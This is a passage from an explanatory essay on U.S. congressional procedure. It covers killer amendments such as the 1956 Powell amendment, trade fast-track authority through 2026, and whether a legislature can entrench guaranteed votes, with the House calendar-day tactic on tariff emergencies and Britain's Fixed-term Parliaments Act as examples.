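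Finocchiaro and Jenkins (2006), in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, set out three conditions:

1. The original bill would beat the status quo.
2. The amended bill would beat the original.
3. The status quo would beat the amended bill.

Together these make a cycle, in which each option loses to another. In the hypothetical 100-member legislature, the irrigation and bus bill that a wetland amendment defeated meets all three conditions.

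Its rural supporters could have saved it by voting against the amendment. If a bill's supporters know one another's preferences and are willing to vote this way, a killer amendment always fails. Finocchiaro and Jenkins think members of Congress seldom lack this knowledge, because party leaders and experienced colleagues can warn them about such an amendment. The harder problem is explaining the vote to constituents.

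### The Powell amendment

In July 1956 the House debated a bill to help states build schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black Democrat from New York, proposed denying the money to states that defied Supreme Court decisions. Two years earlier the Court had ruled against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*. The House adopted Powell's amendment by 225 to 192 and then rejected the bill by 194 to 224.

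The political scientist William Riker made the episode famous as an example of a majority losing its own bill. Futility Closet's *Addition and Subtraction* (2013) retells his account, which divides the House into three groups with roughly these preferences.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |
| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
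| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |

Assuming any two of the three groups could outvote the third, northern and southern Democrats would have passed the original bill. Instead, Republicans and northern Democrats added the amendment, and Republicans and southern Democrats then defeated the amended bill.

Northern Democrats could have saved the bill by voting against the Powell amendment. Denzau, Riker and Shepsle (1985), in *Farquharson and Fenno*, noted that some members apparently voted strategically, while others who were equally able to do so did not. Their explanation was that legislators also campaign for reelection and take positions with voters in mind. A northern Democrat might have had trouble persuading voters that a vote against desegregation was really a vote for schools.

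Critics have mostly attacked the first of the three conditions. The House never voted on the original bill by itself, and Riker assumed that most southern Democrats would have supported it. Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers questioned this assumption in 1990, as others did later. In 2003 Lawrence Evans and colleagues found the tallies that party officials had made before the vote. Many southern Democrats had told the officials that they would support the original bill or were leaning that way, and there were enough of them for it to pass easily. Finocchiaro and Jenkins consider this solid support for Riker. It is good evidence, although telling a party official that you lean yes is easier than voting yes in public.

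Mackie (2003), in *Assuming irrational actors*, raised a different objection. The same issues came up again in 1957, and members who had not voted strategically against the desegregation amendment in 1956 now did so. If their constituents would not tolerate such a vote in 1956, it is hard to see why they tolerated it a year later.

The amendment failed in 1957, but opponents killed the school bill anyway by striking out its enacting clause, the words that give a bill legal force, according to the Clarence Mitchell Papers' *1957-1960 Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation*. In May 1960 the House adopted another Powell amendment to a school bill, by 218 to 181 (Voteview's *86th Congress > House > Vote 136*), and then passed the bill. Opinions may have changed between these votes, so they don't show what would have happened in 1956. Riker's account of that vote is plausible, but the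 1957 bill failed without the amendment and the 1960 bill passed the House with it.

An article in The New York Review of Books makes the second point more broadly. A House committee regularly blocked school-aid bills in the 1940s, sometimes by a single vote. Riders and other maneuvers killed them on the floor in the 1950s, and the Rules Committee then stopped them twice more. A ban on amendments could have prevented only some of these defeats. It would also have kept Powell from getting a vote on whether federal money should be used to build segregated schools.

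### How often killer amendments work

Wilkerson (1999), in *“Killer” Amendments in Congress*, examined 76 supposed killer amendments from 1993 to 1996. He found very little strategic voting and could not attribute any bill's defeat to one of these amendments.

Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched a much longer period. From 1953 to 2004, the House defeated 134 measures on recorded final votes, and in 26 of those cases it had first adopted at least one amendment by a recorded vote. Finocchiaro and Jenkins used members' voting records to place the members on two dimensions, then looked for amendments that introduced a new division and changed who voted with whom. Eight cases remained, including Powell's. After reading accounts of the debates, they concluded that an amendment had actually caused the bill's defeat in at most five cases, or fewer than 4 percent of the defeats.

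One of the five involved a 1974 bill to continue the federal sugar program. The House added wage protections for field workers, which some members had warned would overload the bill. Republicans who might otherwise have supported the bill would not accept these protections, and it failed, 175 to 209. In 1983 the House amended a spending bill so that government employees' health benefits could not cover abortions unless the mother's life was in danger. Most Republicans opposed the bill with or without the change, and it failed after some liberal Democrats abandoned it. The amendment's supporters may have wanted only the abortion restriction, so an amendment can kill a bill even if nobody designed it to.

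Jenkins and Munger (2003), in *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress*, had already added two cases from the years after the Civil War. In one, an amendment about race defeated a bill to fund the College of William and Mary. The House voted on the original bill two months later, which gave researchers a rare chance to check whether a majority had supported it. All five cases known before 2006 concerned race. Voters care about race, labor and abortion and understand these issues without much explanation, which makes a strategic vote harder to defend.

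These studies are good evidence that killer amendments seldom work once they come to a vote, but they cannot show that the threat is harmless, because researchers can count only the amendments that members offered. Leaders may keep a bill off the floor if they expect an amendment to split its supporters, and sponsors may make concessions to a potential amender beforehand. When Powell later announced that he would revive his amendments, a writer for the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson predicted only trouble for the education bill. If leaders had agreed and withdrawn the bill, neither study would have included it.

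Until the early 1970s, House members could not demand recorded votes on most floor amendments, so some earlier killer amendments may be missing from the data. From the 1980s, party leaders increasingly restricted which amendments could come up. All five of Finocchiaro and Jenkins's cases date from before the mid-1980s. Restrictive rules may have prevented later ones, or there may have been few to prevent. Wilkerson's study covers only the later period, so we cannot use it to estimate how often killer amendments would succeed if leaders stopped restricting amendments.

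### When the protection is worth its price

Before banning amendments, a legislature would need to know how likely an amendment is to kill the bill. Suppose the median member's position is 5 on the line from 0 to 10. An open rule produces 5 unless an amendment kills the bill, which leaves the outcome at 0. If that happens with probability *p*, the outcome under an open rule will be, on average, 5*p* away from the median member's position.

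Under a closed rule, a drafter who wants 6 will propose 6, which leaves the median member 1 away. The closed rule is then better for the median member if *p* is above 20 percent. If the drafter wants 9, the median member ends up 4 away, and the closed rule is better only if *p* is above 80 percent. If failure results in 2, the drafter who wants 9 will propose 8, which is as bad for the median member as failure. In that case the closed rule is never the better choice, however high the risk of a killer amendment.

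Choosing a drafter whose goals are close to the legislature's matters at least as much as barring amendments. The base-closure commission had a narrow task, and after a decade of failed closures, Congress had good reason to think the risk of failure was high.

For most other bills, nobody knows *p*. The studies suggest that *p* is low for bills that leaders allow onto the House floor, but the bills they hold back are probably riskier. Finocchiaro and Jenkins suggest studying the Senate next, where leaders have less power to block votes on amendments.

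## Trade fast-track authority

Since the Trade Act of 1974, both chambers of Congress have had a procedure for voting on trade agreements without amendments, which the Senate otherwise has few ways to stop. The President negotiates an agreement and drafts a bill making the necessary changes to American law. If the President has met certain conditions, each chamber votes yes or no on the bill by a deadline. The procedure was usually called fast-track until 2002, when Congress renamed it trade promotion authority, partly because the old name had acquired a bad reputation.

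### Why trading partners wanted a guaranteed vote

The Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs and regulate foreign trade, while the President negotiates with other countries. In 1930 Congress raised tariffs so steeply that other countries retaliated. Four years later it let the President negotiate tariff cuts within preset limits and put them into effect by proclamation, without a further vote. Congress kept renewing this power, which lasted until 1967.

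The arrangement suited tariffs, because Congress could decide in advance how far a rate might fall, but not trade barriers in domestic law, such as product standards and customs rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA) and the Role of Congress in Trade Policy* traces the resulting quarrel to the Kennedy Round, world trade talks that ran from 1963 to 1967. In 1966 Congress passed a resolution telling the Johnson administration to negotiate only on tariffs. The administration nevertheless agreed to change how the United States valued some imports and how it penalized goods sold at unfairly low prices. Congress refused to make either change and gave no president new tariff authority for more than seven years.

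This left foreign governments with little reason to trust American commitments. Congress could keep their most painful concessions while striking out what the United States had offered in return. The two sides would then have to bargain again, so a sensible negotiator would hold something back the first time. In 1974 the Senate Finance Committee reported that trading partners were unwilling to negotiate without some assurance of a vote within a definite period.

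Congress could not set limits in advance on legal changes that nobody had yet negotiated, so it kept the final decision on them but gave up its power to amend or delay.

### From negotiating objectives to a final vote

The voting rules have stayed the same since 1974, while Congress has added to the conditions a president must meet first. Under the 2015 version, the main steps were:

1. Congress listed its negotiating objectives in the law granting the authority. There were 15 overall objectives and 22 principal ones, according to Smith (2021), in *Trade Promotion Authority*, a Heritage Foundation report.
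2. The President gave Congress 90 days' notice before opening talks and another 90 before signing, consulted the trade committees, and published the text 60 days before signing.
3. Within 60 days of signing, the President listed the laws that would have to change. The International Trade Commission, a federal agency, had 105 days to report on the economic effects.
4. The President sent Congress the final text and an implementing bill, which members had to introduce the same day.
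5. Committees had 45 session days to consider the bill, with a possible extension for the Senate Finance Committee. A committee that missed its deadline lost the bill.
6. Each chamber could debate the bill for up to 20 hours. After 15 days any member could force a final vote, which required a simple majority and allowed no amendments.

Congress could take up to 90 session days, or several calendar months, to act on the bill. That period began only when the President submitted the bill, and the law set no deadline for doing so.

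Before the formal process begins, the trade committees usually hold a "mock markup," where they vote on changes to a draft of the bill. The President can ignore the results. In 2006 the Finance Committee unanimously backed an amendment to the bill for an agreement with Oman, but the Bush administration left it out, arguing that an implementing bill could contain only provisions "necessary or appropriate" to the agreement. Congress had written that rule to restrain the President.

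Consultation has had similar limits. Congressional staff told GAO for a 2007 report that the administration met with them frequently and gave them good information, but often too late for them to influence the talks.

### A trade agreement needs a yes

Unlike a base-closure list, a trade agreement that changes American law needs Congress's approval. In 2005 the House approved an agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic by 217 to 215, so one member's switch from yes to no would have produced a tie and defeated the bill. Under the base-closure rules, if the President had vetoed a rejection, opponents would have needed 288 of those 432 votes to override the veto, 73 more than they had.

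Congress did use silent approval for the lesser question of whether to extend the fast-track procedure itself. The 1988 trade law granted the authority until June 1991 and let the President request two more years, which he would get unless either chamber voted against the extension. Opponents forced votes in 1991 and lost, 192 to 231 in the House and 36 to 59 in the Senate. Either chamber alone could have blocked the extension despite *Chadha*, because it would only have been declining to use a special voting procedure.

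### Giving up amendments to stop a scramble for tariffs

The usual explanation for fast-track is foreign governments' demands. *When Is It Optimal to Delegate* (Celik, Karabay and McLaren, 2015) offers a different one, in which members of Congress give up amendments to avoid competing with each other for "protectionist rents," the extra income that tariffs bring to an industry at other people's expense. In the paper's model, this competition would leave most members worse off.

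A hypothetical legislature of five districts, each with a different industry, illustrates the reasoning, which resembles Mayer's account of base closures. A tariff on one industry is worth 8 to its home district but costs every district 2 in higher prices, a net loss of 2 across the five districts. Free trade would leave every district at 0.

If members can amend a trade agreement, any three of the five members can restore the tariffs on their own industries. Each of the three receives 8 and pays 6, for a gain of 2, while the other two districts lose 6 each. A member who is as likely as any other to join the majority can expect 3/5 × 2 − 2/5 × 6 = −1.2, so all five would prefer to give up amendments and get free trade.

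In the model, Congress never grants fast-track if one industry operates in a majority of districts. Suppose three of the five districts make steel, and a steel tariff is worth 3 to each of them but costs all five districts 2 each. The tariff makes the five districts 1 poorer in total, but each steel district gains a net 1, and the three have enough votes to reject fast-track and keep their power to amend.

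Congress is also more likely to grant fast-track when industries are similar in size and evenly spread across districts, because competition hurts members most when none has an advantage. If three of the original five members already knew they would form the majority, each would expect to gain 2, so they would defeat fast-track, 3 to 2.

The third result is that fast-track may not produce free trade if existing tariffs vary widely. Celik, Karabay and McLaren (2012) explain in *When is it Optimal to Delegate*, an earlier version of the article, that most industries may prefer their existing tariffs to free trade. If only three of the five industries have tariffs, their districts are each 2 better off than under free trade, so their members would vote down an agreement abolishing all tariffs. If all five have tariffs, each district receives 8 and pays 10, so every member would vote for the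 agreement.

In the model, Congress has a good reason to delegate even when no foreign government insists on it. But that reason holds only if the president wants lower tariffs than members would choose for their own districts, and the model's account of what members fight about fits the 1930s better than the 1990s.

### From near-unanimity to a three-vote margin

Congress easily passed the early grants of fast-track authority but had more difficulty passing later ones, as these selected votes from the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority* (2024) show.

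| Year | Question | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Create fast-track | 323–36 | 72–4 |
| 1984 | Allow it for agreements with single countries | 386–1 | 96–0 |
| 1988 | Renew it | 376–45 | 85–11 |
| 1993 | Approve the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) | 234–200 | 61–38 |
| 1994 | Approve the agreements creating the World Trade Organization (WTO) | 288–146 | 76–24 |
| 1998 | Renew fast-track | 180–243 | No vote |
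| 2002 | Renew it | 215–212 | 64–34 |
| 2005 | Approve the Central American agreement | 217–215 | 55–45 |
| 2015 | Renew fast-track | 218–208 | 60–38 |
| 2019–20 | Approve the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) | 385–41 | 89–10 |

The authority lapsed in April 1994. President Clinton and Republican leaders both wanted to renew it, but they disagreed about how far trade agreements should cover labor and environmental standards. In 1997 Clinton asked the leaders to withdraw a renewal bill that was about to lose. They brought it back in September 1998, and the House defeated it with the votes of 171 Democrats and 71 Republicans. There was also little urgency, since no major trade talks were under way.

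President George W. Bush got the authority renewed in 2002, after an earlier version passed the House 215 to 214 in 2001. Tucker and Wallach (2008), in *The Rise and Fall of Fast Track Trade Authority*, describe how House leaders won that vote. Their account comes from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigned against fast-track. The leaders kept the voting open for 20 minutes after time ran out and won over several Republicans from textile districts by promising that some imported fabrics would have to be dyed and finished in the United States to enter duty-free. In the model, fast-track prevents this kind of competition for protection, but in 2001 some of it moved to the vote on fast-track itself.

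The 2015 renewal of fast-track almost failed because the House split the bill in two. The Senate had combined fast-track with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for workers who lose their jobs to imports. The renewal bill had no special procedure to protect it, and the House voted on the two parts separately. Both had to pass. Fast-track won, 219 to 211, but the aid program lost, 126 to 302, which stopped the whole bill. Six days later the House passed fast-track without the aid program.

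### The agreement that never came to a vote

One purpose of the 2015 renewal was to help pass the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement between the United States and 11 other countries around the Pacific. The 12 governments signed it in February 2016. President Obama never sent Congress the implementing bill, so the fast-track deadlines never began. In January 2017 the Trump administration told the other signatories that the United States would not ratify it. The other 11 signed a new agreement with limited changes.

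Nobody can be sure that the House would have rejected the TPP, but Obama probably expected it to, because he did not ask for a vote in the more than 11 months between the signing and the end of his term. Fast-track itself had passed the House by only ten votes the June before the signing, so five members changing sides would have defeated it. The procedure could have protected the TPP from amendments, a filibuster and a hostile committee chair, but the agreement still needed majority support.

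Congress has approved every agreement that a president has submitted under fast-track, according to the Congressional Research Service. But presidents decide what to submit and when, so this record may show only that they avoid votes they expect to lose. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, for example, was never submitted. Agreements with Colombia, Panama and South Korea were signed in 2006 and 2007 but did not pass until October 2011. The House had suspended the timetable for the Colombian agreement in 2008.

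President Trump won a majority for the USMCA, which replaced NAFTA, by revising it after it was signed. The three governments signed the agreement in November 2018, but the administration then negotiated privately with House Democrats and strengthened the agreement's labor and environmental rules. The House approved the revised agreement by 385 to 41. House Democrats could demand these changes before the vote because the agreement needed House approval, even though the ban on amendments would have prevented them from making changes later.

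Members outside those talks had much less influence. The committees held no mock markup, and Congress did not receive the new text before members introduced the bill. Senator Pat Toomey, a Republican, objected that the agreement was "meant to restrict trade" and did not qualify for fast-track, Smith reports, but he failed to have the procedure withdrawn. The ban on amendments restricted who could change the deal and when, though the deal still changed after the signing.

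### Making domestic law through diplomacy

Opponents regard fast-track as executive overreach. Tucker and Wallach argue that it lets presidents legislate through diplomacy on subjects that have little to do with trade. The WTO agreements required longer patent terms for medicines and committed the United States to admitting at least 65,000 foreign workers a year under one type of visa. Members of Congress first voted on these terms after the President had signed them, and they could not remove one without rejecting the whole agreement.

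Immigration came up again in the 2003 agreements with Chile and Singapore. The Senate could not amend the immigration provisions, so on the day it approved the agreements, it also passed a nonbinding resolution stating its opinion of those provisions.

A president can also put extra items in the implementing bill. The WTO bill changed how pension plans calculated lump-sum payments and directed regulators to award certain communications licenses within 15 days. In 2015 Congress tried to discourage such additions by adding "strictly" to the requirement that provisions be "necessary or appropriate" to the agreement, but the wording still leaves plenty of room for argument.

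Representative Peter DeFazio, an Oregon Democrat, complained during the 1998 debate that fast-track gave members "plausible deniability." They could tell constituents that they disliked NAFTA's labor provisions but could not change them, without mentioning that Congress had chosen to give up amendments. Base-closure commissions allowed the same blame-shifting, but under fast-track members still had to cast a recorded vote for the agreement.

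The disagreement about overreach is partly about whether bargaining among members is harmful. In the model, it wastes money. Meyer and Sitaraman describe a different view, in which trade is part of domestic economic policy and belongs to Congress because the congressional process includes interest-group bargaining and logrolling. The model's view is more convincing for tariffs, since districts that protect one another's industries can all end up poorer. But members who disagree about patents or visas may just want different policies, and there is no obvious reason to deny them an amendment. A single yes-or-no vote on an entire trade agreement has become harder to justify as these agreements have come to cover more of domestic law.

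### How much depended on the procedure

Opponents also point out that trade grew without fast-track. Tucker and Wallach say it expanded by more than 30 percent between 1995 and 2000, when Clinton lacked the authority, and his administration counted 130 trade and investment agreements made without it. His chief trade negotiator, Charlene Barshefsky, said in 2000 that she did not think the lapse had impeded the administration's main trade goals. In 2001 Congress approved an agreement with Jordan under its ordinary rules, by voice vote in each chamber.

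The growth figure is weak evidence. Trade depends on much more than new agreements, and NAFTA and the WTO agreements, which Congress had approved under fast-track, had only recently taken effect. Most of the 130 agreements must also have been narrow. The Congressional Research Service counts 17 comprehensive free trade or multilateral agreements that Congress has approved since 1979, all but Jordan's under fast-track.

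The Senate votes on those 17 are more informative, because a House majority can already ban amendments and fast-track therefore matters mainly in the Senate. Only the Central American agreement passed on a recorded Senate vote with fewer than 60 in favor. The others apparently had enough support to overcome a filibuster, but amendments might still have endangered some of them. A senator willing to accept a finished agreement might first have voted for an amendment that the other country would refuse.

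The evidence suggests that trade could grow and a small, popular agreement could pass without fast-track. The Central American agreement probably would have failed without it, and it may have protected other agreements from amendments that legislators would otherwise have offered.

### Trade deals since 2021

The authority expired on July 1, 2021. President Biden did not ask Congress to renew it, and it remained lapsed in mid-November 2026. Without it, a president can still make agreements that require no change to American law.

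By March 2026, Trump's second administration had concluded eight agreements on reciprocal trade and ten preliminary deals, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the White House’s plan B on tariffs can give it all* (2026). He gained leverage by threatening sudden, very large tariffs under an emergency-powers law, until the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law did not allow them. Celik and colleagues' argument for delegation does not work well here, because this president wanted tariffs that Congress had not voted for.

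Congress might not get a vote on changes to the USMCA. The agreement was due for an extension in July 2026, but the administration preferred to keep negotiating. Representative Adrian Smith, who chairs the House's trade subcommittee, said there was "a path" on which Congress "wouldn't even have to vote on it," according to Semafor's *Republicans back Trump’s USMCA punt* (2026).

The lapse has thus not returned control of trade to Congress. *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy* (LeClercq, 2026) argues that Congress gave up its main say in negotiations when it let the authority expire. LeClercq, a self-described progressive who was a trade official in Trump's first term, wants Congress to set trade objectives again even if that restrains a future Democratic president.

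Even after Democrats take over Congress, they probably won't have the two-thirds majorities needed to limit Trump's tariff powers over his veto, according to Legal 500's *Post-Election Trade Outlook* (2026). Congress would need the same majorities to renew fast-track if Trump vetoed it. Even if he signed a renewal, he could keep making deals that don't need a vote.

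## Whether a legislature can bind its successors to hold a vote

A president may submit a trade agreement years after Congress wrote the rules for voting on it, when elections have changed the membership of both chambers. Whether the new members must hold the promised vote is a question about entrenchment, which Posner and Vermeule define in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002) as enacting a statute or internal rule that binds later legislative action of the same form. One example is a law that Congress could repeal only by a two-thirds majority.

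A law that an ordinary majority has no power to repeal would bind later members legally. A law can also bind in practice, by making it harder for a majority to change course even though it is free to do so. Levinson and Sachs (2015) call these formal and functional entrenchment. Posner and Vermeule describe the base-closure process as a weak form of entrenchment. Any later majority could have repealed it, but taking the job back from an outside body was politically difficult.

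### The rule against entrenchment

The traditional rule is that no legislature may bind its successors. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, reasoned that a parliament whose laws bound a later parliament would be superior to it, and that Parliament has no superior. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule in 1879 in a case about Canfield, Ohio. The state legislature had "permanently established" the town as a county seat, and a later legislature moved the seat to Youngstown. The Court held that the earlier legislature could not prevent the move.

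Posner and Vermeule want to discard the rule. Their running example is a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. To stop a later majority from repealing the two-thirds requirement first and then the ban, the law could apply the requirement to itself. They conclude that entrenchment is possible and argue that it can be useful. A government that cannot easily repudiate its debts may borrow more cheaply, and legislators who expect to give in to pressure from home can commit themselves in advance, as they did with base closures.

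Posner and Vermeule also argue that ordinary lawmaking already burdens later legislatures. Congress may write a law that expires on a set date, which forces a later Congress to pass it again or lose it. If Congress replaces the park's smooth paths with gravel, a later majority that wants bicycles there must pay to repave them. Posner and Vermeule ask why Congress may keep bicycles out with gravel but not with a voting rule.

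The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a majority that cares enough about bicycles can pay for the paving. Under the two-thirds rule, 60 members out of 100 would need seven of their opponents to agree, however much the 60 were willing to spend.

John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport argued in 1995 that the traditional understanding of legislative power ruled out entrenchment. Posner and Vermeule answered that it was odd to forbid one generation to bind the next on the ground that earlier generations had forbidden it. English law once limited parliaments to three years, but Parliament overrode the limit in 1716. This history can be read as showing either that entrenchment fails or that legislatures keep attempting it.

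Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) replied directly to Posner and Vermeule in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*. Chemerinsky and Catherine Fisk had earlier argued that the Senate's entrenched filibuster rules undermine popular sovereignty and make legislators less accountable. Posner and Vermeule had responded that this argument would also condemn constitutions, since they stop a present majority from doing what it wants.

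Changing the Constitution takes two-thirds of each chamber and three-quarters of the states, but under Posner and Vermeule's proposal, 51 legislators out of 100 could pass a law that a later 66 could not repeal. They reply that a reckless majority can already do lasting damage in many ways, such as giving away the treasury. That is true, but it hardly justifies giving such a majority another way to do so.

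Even opponents of entrenchment accept some obstacles to majority rule. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) gives the example of rules that would make it harder to move the national capital, by requiring hearings or limiting when a bill can come up, and says that nobody would call all of them unlawful. Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, thought legal scholars had made little progress in deciding when stability is worth frustrating a majority.

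### Why a guaranteed vote is only a rule of the chamber

Congress has mostly avoided the legal dispute by not trying to entrench guaranteed votes. The Constitution provides that "Each House may determine the Rules of its Proceedings," and Congress treats the voting procedures in its statutes as such rules. The Congressional Review Act of 1996, which gives Congress a fast procedure for overturning agency regulations, expressly recognizes that either chamber may change that procedure at any time. Posner and Vermeule knew of no comparable statute that lacked such a clause.

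They think the clauses may be sensible for reasons unrelated to entrenchment. If a statute fixed the House's procedure, the House would need the Senate's consent to change it, and the President could veto the change.

A chamber may "enforce, amend, waive, suspend, ignore, or even repeal" a fast-track procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House of Representatives' *Statutory Legislative Procedures* explains that the House customarily readopts these procedures at the start of each Congress, and that its Rules Committee can propose a resolution to vary them, which a simple majority can adopt.

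Courts are unlikely to intervene if a legislature ignores procedures set by an earlier law. When opponents of a 1970s energy law complained that Congress had violated the law's procedural requirements, a federal appeals court held in 1982 that this was not a question for judges.

A guaranteed vote is usually safer in the Senate, where senators can filibuster a resolution to suspend it, but a trade agreement must also pass the House.

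### The House stops the clock on Colombia

President Bush sent Congress the bill for a trade agreement with Colombia on April 8, 2008, against the wishes of the House's Democratic leaders. This started the fast-track timetable for a vote. Two days later the House voted 224 to 195 not to apply the deadlines to this bill.

The trade law has its own provisions for withdrawing fast-track treatment if a president fails to meet the conditions, but the House did not need them and changed its rules instead. Because bills affecting tariffs have to start in the House, the decision also held up the agreement in the Senate.

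Congress approved the agreement in October 2011, still under fast-track, after Colombia had waited three and a half years for a vote that was supposed to come within a few months.

### Days that did not count

In 2025 House leaders found a less obvious way to keep a statutory deadline for a vote from running. Under the National Emergencies Act, a committee has 15 calendar days to report a resolution ending a president's emergency, and the chamber must then vote within three. A chamber can decide otherwise by a recorded vote. President Trump had declared an emergency on February 1 to justify tariffs on Canada, and Democrats wanted to force a vote on ending it.

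The last section of *H. Res. 211*, which the House of Representatives adopted on March 11, 2025, declared that each remaining day of the session "shall not constitute a calendar day" for a resolution ending that emergency, so the committee's 15 days could not run out during that session.

The rest of the resolution set the terms of debate for three unrelated measures, including a bill to fund the government through September. Packaging the calendar clause with these measures protected the leaders' suspension of a guaranteed vote, because a Republican who objected to the clause would also have had to vote against bringing up the funding bill.

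Posner and Vermeule cited the National Emergencies Act as an example of partial entrenchment because, under its terms, a later law can supersede it only by naming it. This clause guards against Congress as a whole repealing the Act by accident, but it does not prevent one chamber from deliberately changing its own rules.

In April a New York Democrat introduced *Amending House Resolution 211* (House of Representatives, 2025), which would have made the days count again. It went to the Rules Committee, which the leaders controlled. Meanwhile, the House also stopped the count for the emergency behind Trump's worldwide tariffs, first through September and then until the end of January 2026, according to Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026).

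Representative Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, said in a floor speech in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Calendar Days* (2026) that enough members had opposed the extension to defeat it, until leaders changed its end date from March 31 to an earlier one. He was surprised when the leaders asked in February to extend it again, to July 31. He normally voted for every rule his party proposed, because otherwise the business of the House "grinds to a halt," but he considered this one an abuse.

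On February 10 he and two other Republicans joined all the Democrats to defeat the rule, 217 to 214, according to The Daily Signal's *House Votes to Revoke Trump’s Tariff Power* (2026). The rule would have passed if two members had switched sides. The next day the House passed the resolution to end the Canadian emergency.

Speaker Mike Johnson said members should wait for the Supreme Court to rule on the tariffs. The delay also spared Republicans an awkward choice between siding with voters, who were unhappy about prices, and siding with Trump. Mascaro and Freking (2026) report in *Trump tariffs on Canada slapped down in 219-211 bipartisan vote* that Trump threatened Republicans who opposed the tariffs with consequences "come Election time, and that includes Primaries!"

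The guarantee failed to force a vote for eleven months, and later in February the Court ruled against the tariffs anyway. But it made leaders keep finding majorities to block the vote, and eventually they could not. Without the guarantee, they could have ignored the resolution indefinitely. A guaranteed vote helps a majority that wants to act against its leaders' wishes, but it does little for anyone else, because a majority that would rather not vote can cancel it.

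Members who invoke such a procedure often get a different vote from the one they wanted. The Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Resolution* (2023) notes that the fast-track rules for votes on military action more often lead to a vote "in relation to" a measure than to a vote on the measure itself. In the tariff dispute, a member could vote for the calendar clause and tell constituents that the vote was procedural.

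### A procedure stretched in the Senate

A majority can also use a guaranteed vote on matters the procedure was not designed to cover. Under the Congressional Review Act, senators cannot filibuster a resolution to overturn an agency regulation, so it needs only a simple majority. In 2025 Republicans wanted to use the act against federal waivers that let California set stricter vehicle-emission standards than the national ones. The Government Accountability Office had concluded that the waivers were not rules under the act, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on procedure, agreed.

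Republicans argued that the Environmental Protection Agency had submitted the waivers as rules and that GAO should not be able to overrule it. In May the Senate voted along party lines to treat the resolutions as eligible. It then voted 51 to 44 to pass one revoking the waiver for California's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. Overcoming a filibuster would have taken 60 votes. Trump signed the resolution in June.

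This also weakens the best example of a legally binding entrenchment in Posner and Vermeule's essay. Under Senate rules, ending debate requires a supermajority, even on a proposal to change the rules, and the rules continue from one Congress to the next. Posner and Vermeule observed in 2002 that later Senates had obeyed them. But a Democratic majority reinterpreted the rules in 2013 to end filibusters on most nominations, and a Republican majority did the same in 2017 for Supreme Court nominations. The filibuster survives for most bills because enough senators still want it.

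### Britain's two-thirds rule

Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 was supposed to stop prime ministers from calling elections whenever it suited them. Under the Act, an early election required either a vote in favour by two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons (434 of 650) or the government's defeat in a vote of confidence.

Boris Johnson, who led a minority government, tried three times in September and October 2019 to win the two-thirds vote that the 2011 act required for an early election. On the last attempt, on October 28, he got 299 votes, 135 short. The next day the government introduced a short bill setting an election for December 12 despite the 2011 act. As an ordinary bill, it needed only a simple majority, and the Commons passed it by 438 to 20.

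That majority would also have met the two-thirds requirement of the 2011 act, but the option of passing a bill by simple majority probably helped produce it. The Labour Party, which had abstained the day before, changed its position after smaller opposition parties made it likely that a bill would pass without Labour. The European Union had also just agreed to postpone Britain's exit, which removed Labour's stated objection to an election. Parliament repealed the 2011 act in 2022.

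### Why a chamber might keep its word

A majority often respects these rules even if it can waive them whenever it likes. In the political scientist Daniel Diermeier's 1995 model of how a chamber deals with its committees, the chamber respects restrictions on its power to amend because it wants committees to keep doing useful work.

The earlier example of a committee's research shows how this can happen. With a closed rule, policy ended up 1 away from what the median member wants, compared with 2 if the committee did no research. If the chamber broke its promise and amended the finished bill, it would gain 1 on that bill. But if the committee never trusted the chamber again, the chamber would lose 1 on each later bill.

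The chamber is therefore better off keeping its promise if it expects more than one further bill from the committee. If there is a three-in-four chance after each bill that another will follow, the chamber can expect three more on average, so it should keep the promise. If the chance is one in four, it can expect an average of only a third of a bill, so it should break the promise.

The same reasoning fits trade policy fairly well. A Congress that wants foreign governments to keep making concessions has reason to hold the votes it promised them. That reason was weaker than usual in 2008, because the authority to negotiate new agreements under fast-track had expired the year before. House leaders in 2025 had even less to lose, because they were breaking a commitment to the members who wanted to end the emergency and did not need those members' cooperation.

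Reputation should also be a poor safeguard for a commission that writes one list and disbands. Its members have no future work to withhold.

### When canceling the vote does not help

A better safeguard is to choose what happens if nobody votes. The effect of a canceled vote depends on which side needed it.

| Procedure | What the vote is on | If one chamber never votes |
|---|---|---|
| Trade agreement | Approving the agreement | Existing law stands |
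| Emergency under current law | Ending the emergency | The emergency continues |
| Base-closure list | Rejecting the list | The closures go ahead |
| Emergency under the proposed ARTICLE ONE Act | Continuing the emergency | The emergency ends |

In the first two cases, a House majority that dislikes the expected result can prevent it by declaring that days do not count toward the deadline for a vote. Under the base-closure law, this would not have helped opponents of the closures, because they needed a new law and canceling the vote would have made it harder to pass. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, it would not have prolonged the emergency either. The 30-day limit on the emergency itself would be part of the law, and the House cannot extend a legal deadline that applies outside its own proceedings without the Senate and the President.

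The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs* treats the 2026 vote as an example of why Congress struggles to constrain presidents. The current default is a large part of the reason, because the House could not end the emergency alone even after it recovered its right to vote.

Money can constrain a later Congress in a similar way. Once Congress began paying for base closures in advance, opponents could no longer just withhold the next payment and would have needed a majority to take the money back. Reopening a base also becomes expensive once the Pentagon has moved the troops and sold the land, just as it would be expensive to pave over the gravel in Posner and Vermeule's park.

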